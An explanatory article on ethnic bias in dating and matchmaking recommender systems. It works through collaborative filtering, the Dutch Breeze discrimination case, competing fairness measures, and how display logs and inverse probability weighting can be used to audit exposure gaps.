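# Bias in recommendation and matchmaking systems, and how far users' choices can reveal it

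## How recommendation and matchmaking systems learn from choices

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will choose, then selects and orders what to show. Online shops use one to suggest products, streaming services to suggest songs and films, and social networks to fill a feed. A matchmaking system, which researchers call a reciprocal recommender, suggests people to people: a partner to a single person, an applicant to an employer, or a flatmate to someone with a spare room. Its suggestion succeeds only if both sides accept. Both kinds of system learn largely from what users click, like, skip and accept. If users tend to pass over members of some ethnic or religious group, the data the system learns from includes that tendency, even if no engineer intended it.

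### One suggestion, from candidate to training data

Suppose a user, Ben, opens a dating app with a million members. Scoring every profile carefully would take too long, so a fast first stage selects perhaps a few hundred candidates who fit Ben's age range and distance and resemble people he liked before. A second model then estimates the chance that Ben will press "like" on each candidate, using profile data (age, place, the profile text, sometimes the photographs) and past choices. The system sorts the candidates by that estimate, often with some adjustment for other goals, and shows the top few. Ben likes one and passes on the rest. The system logs those responses, and the next round of training adjusts the model's parameters so that its estimates fit them better.

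Industrial recommenders for other goods are built in much the same way. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, examined a podcast recommender at Spotify in which a neural network selects a pool of podcasts for each listener and a later component ranks them. The network trains on user features, podcast identifiers and a yes-or-no label inferred from listeners' behaviour, not from opinions they were asked to give. A like on a dating app is more deliberate than a few minutes of listening, but it too records only how someone responded to a profile they were shown. If the first stage leaves a person out, that person is never ranked or shown, so nobody can respond to them and the log of choices does not record the omission.

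### Collaborative filtering, and how it picks up ethnicity

Collaborative filtering is a common way to make the prediction. It estimates one user's choices from the choices of other users with similar histories. *Dating Through the Filters* (Nader, 2021) explains it with groceries. If most shoppers who buy chips also buy salsa, the system can offer salsa to anyone with chips in the basket, without any information about what either product is. A dating app can do the same with profiles. In the invented table below, the question marks stand for profiles that the user has not yet seen.

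| User | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | like | like | pass | pass |
| Ben | like | like | pass | ? |
| Carla | pass | pass | like | like |
| Dev | pass | ? | like | like |

Ben agrees with Ana on all three profiles that both have judged, and with Carla on none, so a system that copies the most similar user predicts that Ben will pass on profile 4. Dev agrees with Carla three times out of three, so it predicts that Dev will pass on profile 2.

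With millions of rows, engineers usually compress the table. They give each user and profile a short list of numbers (a vector), chosen so that multiplying a user's vector by a profile's vector reproduces the known likes. In this example, one number each is enough, with +1 for Ana, Ben and profiles 1 and 2, and −1 for Carla, Dev and profiles 3 and 4. The product is +1 for every like in the table and −1 for every pass, and it fills both blanks with −1.

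Now suppose that profiles 1 and 2 belong to people of one ethnic group and profiles 3 and 4 to people of another. The table has no column for ethnicity, but the single number separates the two groups perfectly, so it works as a group label (a record of who belongs to which group). A new user who likes profile 1 will see profile 2 next, rather than 3 or 4, because of the pattern in the other four users' choices. That one like reveals almost nothing about the new user's own attitude to ethnicity.

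The table would look the same if profiles 1 and 2 belonged to hikers, profiles 3 and 4 belonged to people who go clubbing, and Ana and Ben cared only about hiking. More rows of the same kind would not show which explanation is true. When two explanations predict the same data, statisticians say that the true one is not identifiable from those data. This problem is a large part of why prejudice is hard to prove from likes.

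Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how well such a proxy works on real data in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They collected the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, compressed each person's Likes to 100 numbers and fitted a simple regression to those numbers. Given one African American and one white user at random, the model could tell which was which 95% of the time. The researchers had assigned ethnicity by looking at the profile pictures of a random 7,000 users, so the model predicted perceived rather than self-reported ethnicity. Few of the predictive Likes were explicit. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay in the study had liked an openly gay page, and the predictions relied on popular but only mildly informative pages such as Britney Spears.

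Recommenders store the same sort of information without being instructed to. In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained three standard models on a million film ratings from about 6,000 people, with no gender in the training data. They could then predict gender from the user vectors with a balanced accuracy of 71 to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. At Spotify, Beattie and colleagues studied a model that used gender as an input, and a classifier recovered listeners' gender from its vectors 99% of the time. When they retrained the model without that input, the classifier was still right about 82 or 83% of the time. The podcast vectors were also associated with gender, sports with male listeners and true crime with female ones, and removing the input weakened those associations by only about a fifth.

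These experiments show that the vectors contain the information, but not that a ranking uses it to anyone's disadvantage, and the two recommender studies concern gender. Applying the finding to ethnicity on a dating app is a modest further step, since the method needs only a pattern in the likes, and Nader cites several studies in which daters choose partly along racial lines. Deleting the ethnicity field from a database is therefore a weak safeguard. It can also make auditing harder, because an auditor needs some group label to check what the system does.

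### When the items are people

Unlike a system that recommends novels, a matchmaking system has to estimate two probabilities, because both people must agree to a match. If the chance that Ben likes Farah is 0.20 and the chance that Farah likes Ben is 0.10, the chance of a match once each has looked at the other is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, assuming that neither answer affects the other. Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020) report in *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, a survey of the field, that many designs instead combine the two scores with a harmonic or weighted mean. The harmonic mean of 0.20 and 0.10 is about 0.13, which is adequate for ranking candidates but is not the probability of a match.

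A match requires two people to like each other, so its chance is the product of their chances of liking each other. This enlarges differences between groups. Suppose people in two groups have a 0.20 chance of liking a member of their own group and a 0.10 chance of liking a member of the other. The chance of a match is then 0.04 within a group and 0.01 across groups. The twofold difference in likes becomes a fourfold difference in matches, even before a system ranks anyone. If a system then ranks candidates by their chance of a match, group membership can offset a fourfold difference due to everything else about them.

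People can like only what they have looked at, and a system influences what they look at far more directly than what they like. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Tomita and Yokoyama (2026) therefore multiply each side's chance of liking by the chance that the person examines that place in the list. One common assumption is that the chance of examining falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the list. For a job service, *MODE* (2026) sets out the corresponding steps: the candidate looks at a vacancy, the candidate applies, the employer looks at the application, and the employer accepts. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.20, 0.8 and 0.10, the chance of a match is 0.008, less than half the 0.02 that the two preferences alone would give.

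The people being recommended also have limited attention. A shop can recommend the same novel to a million readers, but a person who gets five hundred likes in a week cannot answer them all. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012), in its account of an early dating recommender, notes that a service can recommend each person only a limited number of times. In some services, a successful match also takes both people out of the pool. Places near the top of other people's lists are therefore scarce, and the people competing for them have their own interests. Unlike a novel, a person at the bottom of every list is harmed, because they get no dates or interviews and cannot see why. Tomita and Yokoyama therefore treat designing such a system as a problem of dividing up opportunities to appear.

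### What to count, and where bias can sit

Four quantities describe how a system treats two groups. Exposure is how often, and how prominently, the system shows a person or item to users. The like rate is the share of displays that end in a positive choice. The choice gap is the difference in like rate between two groups when the system does show them, and the exposure gap is the difference between them in exposure per member. In this invented example, every display counts alike:

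| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 100 |
| Displays | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Likes | 2,000 | 600 |
| Exposure per member | 100 | 40 |
| Like rate | 20% | 15% |

The choice gap is 5 percentage points and the exposure gap is 60 displays per member. Members of group A receive 20 likes each and members of group B receive 6, a ratio of 3.3. Like rates account for a factor of 1.33 and displays for a factor of 2.5, so someone who counted only likes would attribute to users' choices a difference that comes mostly from what the system showed them.

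Bias can arise in the users, the records or the ranking. Bias in the users means that people choose unequally between otherwise similar candidates, regardless of the order in which they see them. The dating app Coffee Meets Bagel gave this explanation when users who had selected "no preference" for ethnicity complained that they mostly saw people of their own ethnicity. In a reply quoted by Nader, the developers said their data showed that such users still preferred their own ethnicity, "subconsciously or otherwise". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 280*, the founder defended the practice as a way to maximise the rate of connections when the app had too little information about a user. BuzzFeed News attributed the problem to the setting's ambiguity. Daters meant that they were open to everybody, but the algorithm treated them as people who would not mind seeing a single group.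 The public evidence consists of users' complaints and the company's own account. Even if the company was right about its users, it made a ranking decision when it turned an average tendency into daily suggestions from one group.

The records are biased because a log contains outcomes only for the pairs that an earlier version of the system displayed. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno, 2025) formalizes this by giving each pair of users a probability of being displayed under the old ranking, with an outcome logged only if the pair was displayed. Popular people had high probabilities, so they dominate the log. A model that trains on the log as though it were a fair sample learns a great deal about them and little about everyone else, and its next ranking can repeat the skew in a feedback loop. The bias can also make a group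 look more widely liked than it is. If the old system showed members of group B only to the users most likely to accept them, their recorded like rate will be higher than it would be among users at large.

A ranking can be unequal even when users are nearly impartial and the records are sound. Tomita and Yokoyama give an example with one person on one side and two on the other. Suppose a woman's list holds two men who are both certain to like her, and she has a 1.00 chance of liking one and a 0.98 chance of liking the other. She always examines the first place and examines the second half the time. To get the most matches, the system must always put the slightly preferred man first. His chance of a match is then 1.00 and the other man's is 0.49. If the two took turns at the top, their chances would be 0.75 and 0.735, and the expected number of matches would drop from 1.49 to 1.485. The fixed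 order therefore gives one man about twice the other's chance in order to gain 0.005 of a match. The halving of attention is a modelling convention, not a measurement of real daters, but any steep fall in attention between first and second place has a similar effect. If the 0.02 difference followed group lines across a whole membership, a difference in choices too small for most studies to detect would become a large difference in exposure.

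### The same question with different stakes

Dating services, job boards, house-share sites and social networks all record who accepted whom, and their operators must decide whether to base recommendations on the patterns in those records. Methods transfer easily between these fields. Palomares and colleagues cover dating, recruitment, online learning and social media in a single framework, with house-sharing as a newer use. Software is also making more of the decisions that users once made themselves. Hinge and Grindr are among the dating apps now turning to AI matchmakers, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026).

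Dating, hiring, housing and friend-suggestion systems differ in how much say the chooser ought to have. Most people think nobody owes anybody a date, and would not want a company or a state to overrule an adult's choice of partner, even a prejudiced one. Whether the company should build that prejudice into everyone else's list is a separate question. An employer or a landlord has a much weaker claim to choose by ethnicity. Many countries forbid it, and the person rejected loses an income or a home, so recruiters' past clicks are a weak justification for a skewed list of applicants. In friend suggestions, a single refusal does little harm, and some networks let people follow each other without consent, so only one side's choice counts. But acquaintances pass on news of jobs, rooms and possible partners, and a network that keeps introducing people to others of their own group affects who hears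 it.

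## Deciding what counts as bias and which number would show it

In 2023 the Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm showed users with a dark skin or a non-Dutch background less often than other users. Breeze wanted to correct this, but a company that favours one ethnic group can itself break the law, so it first asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) what it was allowed to do. The Institute judges possible cases of discrimination, and its decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory. In *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) describe the case as one of the first in Europe to apply ordinary discrimination law to an algorithm. The Institute found bias without any measurement of it, and its conclusion is hard to turn into a number.

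### How the Institute reasoned

Breeze had about 30,000 active users a month. It shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day. When two people like each other, it skips the usual chat, charges them for the match and has them arrange a date. Breeze users can't keep rejecting profiles until better ones appear, as Tinder users can, so Breeze's ranking has more influence on whom people meet.

The suspicion began when some users complained in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. Breeze then examined its app and concluded that it probably showed dark-skinned users less. According to Breeze, daters often prefer their own ethnicity and most of its users are light-skinned, so a dark-skinned user will on average have a lower "match percentage". *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024), an earlier draft of their commentary,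 defines this as the combined chance that two people like each other. Because the algorithm favours profiles with a high match percentage, it favours light-skinned users. Breeze added that it did not know exactly how the algorithm arrived at the percentage.

The Institute accepted that app users may legally prefer some ethnicities when choosing a date, but the Dutch Equal Treatment Act forbids businesses to discriminate when they offer goods or services. The Institute held that Breeze offers a service because it actively helps bring people together. Although anyone may join, the Institute interpreted "access" broadly, so that dark-skinned users have less access if the app works sufficiently worse for them.

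Discrimination law distinguishes two ways of treating groups unequally. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. An algorithm does this when a variable, category or selection instrument explicitly refers to a protected group, according to *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods. Breeze did not ask users for their ethnicity, and its matching algorithm used profile texts and past likes but not photographs. The Institute therefore found no direct discrimination.

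Patterns of likes can separate ethnic groups without any ethnicity field, so that finding reveals little about what the algorithm had learned. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report the Institute commissioned, Weerts (2026) explains that lawyers broadly regard leaving out protected characteristics as enough to avoid direct discrimination. She adds that some scholars have recently favored extending the ban on direct discrimination to certain proxies, variables that stand in for a protected characteristic. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because direct discrimination is lawful only under a few specific exceptions, whereas a company may defend indirect discrimination by giving good reasons for it.

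Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. *Wat is nodig om discriminatie door algoritmes bij werving en selectie*, a factsheet for employers from the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, gives the example of software that rejects every applicant with a gap in their CV. Women more often have such a gap because they interrupt work when they have children. Based on Breeze's own account of its algorithm, the Institute concluded that the app showed dark-skinned users less often and that this disadvantage amounted to indirect discrimination.

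Breeze had asked whether it could adapt the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match. The Institute replied that Breeze had to remove the effect because it had offered no justification for it. The correction would not be positive discrimination, since it would give nobody a privileged position. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* quotes a translation in which the app would introduce dark-skinned users "only" as often as the others. Dutch law allows positive discrimination only in reasonable proportion to an existing disadvantage. The Institute had applied that limit to Eindhoven University of Technology, which reserved all its academic vacancies for women in 2019. It rejected that plan and approved a later version confined to disciplines where women held fewer than 35% of posts.

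De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Weerts and several co-authors agree with the Institute but expect courts following current European case law to treat such corrections as quotas. Quotas must meet strict conditions; for instance, they may be used only to break ties.

### A finding without a measurement

The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions and had no figures for how often the app showed each group. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find the assumptions plausible, citing American and European research on ethnic preferences in online dating, but point out that only a statistical analysis could establish a disadvantage.

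The argument itself also has a gap. Suppose that 80% of users are light-skinned, and that everyone likes 20% of the profiles from their own group and 10% of the others. When shown to a random viewer, a light-skinned user has a 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 18% chance of a like, and a dark-skinned user has a 12% chance. A system that ranked everyone by this average would put light-skinned users first. But a system that estimated each chance from both the viewer's group and the candidate's would show light-skinned viewers only light-skinned people, and dark-skinned viewers only dark-skinned people, because each group likes its own members more often. If every viewer received the same number of suggestions, the two groups would have equal average exposure, even though their lists were segregated. A system that predicted every individual choice correctly, and filled each list at random from the profiles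 that the viewer would like, would produce a result between these two, with dark-skinned users getting about 16% of the displays while making up 20% of users.

So the minority's exposure depends on the ranking method as well as on own-group preference and the light-skinned majority. A ranking that relies on general popularity, especially for new users with little data, would lower that exposure. The preferences of minority users themselves could also lower it. In a European study cited by de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Potârcă and Mills found that dark-skinned people were more likely to state a preference for light-skinned people than for other ethnicities outside their own. Either mechanism could have affected exposure at Breeze, but the complaints in the survey cannot show this, because even a random list would contain few dark-skinned people when most users are light-skinned.

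Evidence mattered more in other decisions by the Institute. In October 2023, a month after the Breeze decision, it ruled on a dark-skinned student's complaint that exam-monitoring software had failed to recognise her face properly. The university overturned the presumption of indirect discrimination by proving that the software had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students. In 2025 the Institute decided against Meta after research found that Facebook showed advertisements for jobs as receptionists and primary school teachers mainly to women, and those for jobs as mechanics and electricians mainly to men. Breeze, by contrast, reported its suspicion voluntarily and had no opponent with a reason to test it.

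The Institute also left open whether Breeze had broken the law. Indirect discrimination is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Breeze did not offer this defence, and the Institute thought it irrelevant to the questions before it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider how Breeze might have defended itself. Finding people suitable dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and Breeze could probably show that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions would. Necessity would be harder to show, because it depends on whether another workable algorithm could produce matches with less harm to dark-skinned users. They conclude that Breeze may never have discriminated illegally, but its poor understanding of its own algorithm would have hurt its case. The Institute warns employers in its factsheet that they must be able to explain a distinction to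 justify it, and that complex algorithms make this difficult.

### What Breeze did next

A year after the decision, the analyst who had raised the problem wrote an abstract for a conference talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (Crul, 2024). It described consultations with experts and an attempt to audit the system without breaking privacy law, but reported no results. Such an audit is difficult because European privacy law largely prevents a dating app from processing the ethnicity data it needs.

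Breeze now publishes an explanation of its recommendations, last updated on 18 November 2026. The system now converts a profile's text and photographs into a numerical representation, then compares it with those of other users and with an average of the profiles that the viewer accepted before. This representation could well contain information about skin colour. That would not automatically be direct discrimination, since no variable has to identify an ethnic group, but the use of photographs changes one of the facts behind the Institute's finding.

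Users can join communities on Breeze, some of which relate to a nationality or ethnicity. As a precaution against bias, the model does not use a community's name or topic. When two people belong to the same community, though, it does use how often the viewer has liked that community's members. Breeze acknowledges that this can still reflect ethnic preferences, in either direction. Newcomers mostly see profiles that are popular with other users, and people with high match chances still appear relatively often. Breeze's explanation gives no exposure figures by group, so an outsider cannot tell whether the suspected gap existed in 2023 or exists now.

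### May a system reproduce what its users prefer?

The Institute held that users may have ethnic preferences but that Breeze must not amplify them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that this leaves open whether an app may reproduce those preferences without amplifying them. The Institute's reasoning supports both answers. If Breeze must introduce dark-skinned users as often as everyone else, it must not reproduce a preference that would reduce their exposure. But if that is the rule, it is hard to see why the Institute singled out amplification.

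The natural argument for letting an app reproduce its users' ethnic preferences is that users should be free to choose. If people may choose dates by ethnicity, an app that predicts their choices accurately is only saving them time. When the app shows a handful of suggestions a day, a profile that the viewer will certainly decline takes the place of one they might like, and the person on that profile gains exposure but no date. Minority users may also want a partner from their own background. If their group makes up a fifth of the membership, only about one in five people on a random list will share that background, so they may welcome a system that predicts this preference. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that some users will leave the app if equalising exposure makes everyone wait longer for a match.

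This argument is hard to reconcile with the definition of indirect discrimination, which depends on the effect of a practice, whatever caused that effect. A company still has to justify an exposure gap that accurately reproduces users' tastes. Weerts explains that if what an algorithm predicts is associated with a protected characteristic, an accurate algorithm will reproduce the association, which can lead to unequal treatment in the legal sense. Her examples include hiring software that learns from prejudiced recruiters, and her account does not require the software to be more biased than the recruiters were. Amplification worsens the effect, but the law still applies without it.

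A prediction can also impose a preference on people who do not hold it. For example, a new user who has liked only two profiles may see a list based on other users' tastes. Nader argues that collaborative filtering can make daters behave more alike in this way and worsen their racial biases. If so, the system will have partly shaped the preferences it later reproduces.

Finally, sorting by predicted likes turns a small difference in preference into a large one in exposure, as in Tomita and Yokoyama's example of the two men. If viewers like 20% of one group and 18% of another, and the candidates are otherwise alike, the second group may never appear in a list of five. A designer who wants exposure to reproduce viewers' preferences therefore has to depart from plain ranking.

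The case for reproducing users' preferences is fairly strong when a system follows a pattern that one person has shown over many choices, but weak when it guesses from other people's choices. A single average for the whole app combines both situations. In hiring and housing, where the chooser has less say, the case mostly fails. Even someone who accepts reproduction in dating must define faithful reproduction, which requires a measure.

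### Four ways to measure the same ranking

European law does not prescribe a formula. Weerts lists four questions an analyst must settle before calculating anything: which outcome to compare and whether it is a real disadvantage, which personal characteristic to examine, which population to study, and how large a difference calls for action. For Breeze, the outcome is exposure and the characteristic is skin colour or origin. The choice of population matters because Breeze filters profiles by city, age range and language before it ranks them. In a national comparison, a difference between cities could therefore look like a difference between ethnic groups.

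Many audits of algorithms compare error rates, such as how often a fraud detector wrongly flags innocent people in each group. Error rates suit a recommender badly because an error would be failing to introduce two people who would have liked each other, and nobody knows what people would think of profiles they never saw. Weerts describes the same difficulty in fraud detection, where an agency knows the truth only about the people it has investigated. Measures of exposure avoid this problem because they don't depend on what people would think of unseen profiles.

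Write E(A) for exposure per member in the majority and E(B) for the same figure in the minority. Equal exposure, which computer scientists call demographic parity, requires

E(A) = E(B).

Equal exposure is the plainest reading of the Institute's decision. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it fits romance rather well, since everyone on a dating app has an equal claim to appear, but they describe a case in which it goes wrong. Members of one minority tend to find a partner after one date and leave, while members of another like to date several people first. The app stops showing people who have left, so it shows the first minority less, which breaks equal exposure without obviously harming anybody.

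Conditional demographic parity compares only users who are alike in some relevant respect, c, such as how active they are:

E(A | c) = E(B | c) for every value of c.

Weerts illustrates the idea with an invented hiring algorithm that selects 60% of men and 33% of women. It selects 80% of both men and women with much experience, but 40% of men and 30% of women with little. Experience accounts for most of the overall gap, and the ten-point gap among applicants with little experience deserves investigation. She writes that, of the standard measures, this kind generally comes closest to the European legal test for indirect discrimination, provided the analyst chooses the right comparison. The choice is limited in practice because each added condition splits the data further. Splitting two hundred minority users by five levels of activity, four age bands and two sexes would leave an average of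 five people in each group.

Exposure proportional to like rate is a form of what researchers call equity. With q(A) and q(B) for the two groups' like rates, it requires

E(A) / q(A) = E(B) / q(B).

The formula assumes that people should receive exposure in proportion to merit, and it uses popularity as a measure of merit. This is uncontroversial for books, but De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it less fitting in dating, because it implies that ethnic groups differ in merit. An auditor can still use the formula to test for amplification without accepting that implication, because it gives the exposure that users' choices would produce under one simple rule, exposure in proportion to popularity.

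Exposure can be both equal and proportional to like rate only if the two like rates are the same. Disputes over fairness often arise from such conflicts between definitions. For example, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates American defendants' risk of reoffending, was discriminatory, while Flores and colleagues used another definition of fairness and concluded that it was fair.

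Causal fairness approaches the problem from the other end, by asking which causes of a gap are acceptable. Let E(g, a, q) be the exposure that a person would get as a member of group g with activity a and like rate q. Suppose an auditor accepts low activity as a reason for low exposure but does not accept other users' ethnic preferences. The unfair part of a minority member's exposure gap is then

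E(A, a, q′) − E(B, a, q),

where a and q are that member's actual activity and like rate, and q′ is the like rate they would have had as a member of the majority. Nobody can observe q′, so the result depends on a model of what causes what, and two reasonable experts may draw different models. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the method better at organising a discussion than at measuring fairness. Practitioners seem to agree. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector and found hardly any use of the closely related counterfactual measures, while all 14 looked at over- and underrepresentation.

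### One example in which they disagree

A hypothetical dating app has 800 majority users and 200 minority users. It shows each majority user's profile 11 times and each minority user's profile 6 times, for a total of 10,000 displays. Viewers like 20% of the majority profiles they see and 18% of the minority ones. Minority users are active on 60% as many days as majority users.

The raw exposure ratio is 6 / 11 = 0.55. Dividing by activity gives 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.91, which is close to the like-rate ratio of 18 / 20 = 0.90. The table shows the ratio under each rule and how the same 10,000 displays would have to be divided to satisfy that rule. A ratio of 1.00 would mean that the app already satisfies it.

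| Rule | Minority-to-majority ratio | Displays per minority user | Displays per majority user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Equal exposure per active day | 0.91 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Exposure proportional to like rate | 0.61 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Proportional to like rate, per active day | 1.01 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| What the app did | – | 6.0 | 11.0 |

Every row describes the same app and the same users, but the result depends on the auditor's measure. Under the equal-exposure rule, each minority user should get four more displays. If the auditor divides by active days, the shortfall shrinks to half a display. If the auditor also adjusts for like rates, the minority comes out very slightly ahead.

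Whether the app amplifies bias depends on the same choice of baseline. If the baseline is like rates alone, the app amplifies heavily, turning a 10% shortfall in likes into a 45% shortfall in exposure. If the baseline also includes activity, the app reproduces users' preferences almost exactly. Anyone who claims that a system does or doesn't amplify bias has to state the baseline, because the claim is meaningless without one.

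Causal fairness clarifies what the argument is about, though it adds no new ratio. Suppose the ranking follows the rule exposure = 55 × activity × like rate, with majority activity set at 1. A majority user then gets 55 × 1 × 0.20 = 11 displays and a minority user gets 55 × 0.6 × 0.18 = 5.9, very close to the app's actual figures. An auditor who accepts activity as a fair cause of lower exposure but rejects users' preferences replaces 0.18 with 0.20 and gets 6.6, so the unfair shortfall is about 0.7 of a display. An auditor who accepts the preferences but thinks the low activity results from unfairness replaces 0.6 with 1 and gets 9.9, a shortfall of about 4. Rejecting both causes gives a shortfall of about 5. The extra displays would have to come from other users' share, which these calculations leave out. The dispute about preferences attracts most of the moral argument, but in this example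 it affects less than one display per person, compared with about four for the dispute about activity.

The figures are also uncertain, partly because the app displayed minority profiles only 1,200 times. Even if each display were an independent trial, a 95% confidence interval for the like-rate ratio would run from about 0.79 to 1.02, so viewers may not prefer majority profiles at all. The app's past ranking may also have skewed the logged like rates. Weerts notes that with thousands of cases, by contrast, even a difference of 0.001 in selection rates can be statistically significant, and somebody still has to decide whether it matters.

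### When low activity is itself a result

Dividing by active days may not be neutral, even though an app has little reason to show people who never open it. At Breeze, activity affects exposure by design. The model takes into account whether a user has recently opened the app, and Breeze guarantees that when a user likes someone, the app will show that person the user's profile. People who visit less often have fewer chances to like anybody, so they get fewer of these guaranteed displays.

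The influence can also run the other way. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that people may become less active when they have little success, so an apparently neutral attribute such as activity may be a direct result of discrimination. For example, suppose both groups start out equally active, viewers like minority profiles 90% as often as majority profiles, and the app sets exposure in proportion to like rate and activity. Suppose also that people who receive 10% fewer likes become about 7% less active (activity varies with likes received to the power 0.7). Every figure below is the minority's level as a share of the majority's.

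| Round | Activity | Exposure | Likes received | Exposure per active day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Eventually | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The process settles with activity near 60% and an exposure ratio of 0.55, almost exactly as in the example app. Minority users were just as keen as other users at the start. The whole gap came from a 10% difference in like rates and minority users' discouragement. Exposure per active day stayed at 0.90 throughout, so an auditor who looked only at that column would have seen no change.

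The response of 0.7 is invented and chosen to fit. Real daters may react much less, or visit more often when they are short of matches. Low activity can also have causes outside the ranking, some within the company's control. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest could have kept away some Muslim users. It has since let users choose other places. If a group is inactive because the service suits it badly, dividing by active days leaves that disadvantage out of the measure as well.

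A simple check is to compare how active the two groups are in their first week on the app, before success or failure has had time to affect them. If minority users already open it only 60% as often that week, discouragement cannot be the main reason for their lower activity. A better test is to give randomly chosen members extra displays for a few weeks. If they then come back on more days than the others, low exposure causes part of the low activity, and the figure of 0.91 understates the gap.

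## Recording what was shown, what was chosen and who belongs to which group

To compare exposure, activity or rates of likes between groups, an analyst needs a log of what the system displayed and how people responded, and a label for each person's group. A log detailed enough to train a ranking model can still lack information that an audit needs.

### What a display log has to contain

The log needs a row for every display, whatever the viewer did next. Here is an invented extract.

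| Time | Viewer | Profile | Position | Viewer's filters | Chance of display | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14 | Ben | Farah | 1 | 25–35, within 10 km | 0.50 | like |
| 20:14 | Ben | Gita | 2 | 25–35, within 10 km | 0.05 | pass |
| 20:14 | Ben | Hana | 3 | 25–35, within 10 km | 0.05 | none |

If the company keeps only likes, its log contains only Farah's row. Ben turned Gita down, may never have scrolled as far as Hana, and could not see Ines because the system left her off the list. All three women are missing from the log, so an analyst cannot distinguish people users do not want from people the system never showed them.

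Position matters because viewers are less likely to look at profiles lower in a list. Suppose viewers like 20% of the profiles they look at, whichever group the profile belongs to. The system puts group A first, where every viewer looks, and group B third, where only a third of them do. Group A then gets a like from 20% of displays and group B from 6.7%, so the analyst finds a 13-point gap even though viewers have no preference between the groups. An app that shows one profile at a time and waits for an answer largely avoids this problem.

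Ben's filters rule out everyone who lives more than 10 km away, so the analyst should compare only people whom his list could have included. Some American apps let users filter by ethnicity directly, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, but Breeze does not. People change their filters, so the log has to record the ones that applied when the list was made. It must also include the candidates' filters, which may exclude Ben.

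Without timestamps, an analyst would mix displays from before and after a change in the ranking, and could not identify a user's first week. The analyst also needs to know what was on the screen. Since 2018 the home-rental platform Airbnb has hidden a guest's photograph from the host until the host accepts the booking, so the photograph could have influenced rejections only before that change.

### Correcting for the chance of display

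Even a complete display log is skewed by the ranking that decided what to show. Suppose 1,000 people could be shown a profile from group B. If 200 keen viewers each have a 30% chance of liking it and the other 800 each have a 5% chance, the expected like rate among all of them is 10%. But if the ranking shows the profile to half of the keen viewers and 5% of the others, the expected like rate in the log is about 23%.

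| Viewers | Number | Chance of display | Displays | Likes | Weight per like | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Others | 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 140 | 32 | – | 100 |

The like rate in the log is 32 / 140, or 23%. If everyone has an 18% chance of liking a typical profile from group A, and the system shows such profiles to all kinds of viewers equally often, then group B looks 5 points more popular than group A in the log, when it is really 8 points less popular.

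The correction is to divide each response by its chance of display. Someone who had a 5% chance of seeing the profile stands in for 20 similar people, 19 of whom did not see it. In symbols,

like rate = (1 / N) × Σ (y / p),

where N is the number of people who could have seen the profile, the sum runs over the displays, y is 1 for a like and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance of display. This gives 100 / 1,000, the correct 10%. Statisticians call the method inverse probability weighting. There is a simple check on it: the weights of all displays, liked or not, should add up to about N. Here they do (100 × 2 + 40 × 20 = 1,000), and a total far from N would suggest that the recorded chances are wrong. Where position matters, the analyst also multiplies p by the chance that the viewer looks at that place in the list.

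Weighting gives rare displays a lot of influence. Two likes make up 40% of the weighted total. With 40 displays to the less keen viewers and a 5% like rate, there is a 13% chance that those viewers give no likes, and the estimate would then fall to 6%. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but moves it back towards the figure from the skewed log.

Weighting cannot correct for displays that had no chance of happening. If the 800 others never see the profile, their like rate could be anything, so the overall rate could be anywhere between 6% and 86%. An ordinary ranking that always shows the top five creates this problem, because each pair's chance of display is either 1 or 0.

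The remedy is to occasionally show a profile drawn at random from those that pass the filters, and to mark it in the log. This need not inconvenience users much. If each of Breeze's roughly 30,000 monthly users saw one random profile a month, a group with a fifth of the members would be shown at random about 6,000 times a month. Around 3,800 displays of each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between like rates of 10% and 12%. Studying one age band in one city would take much longer.

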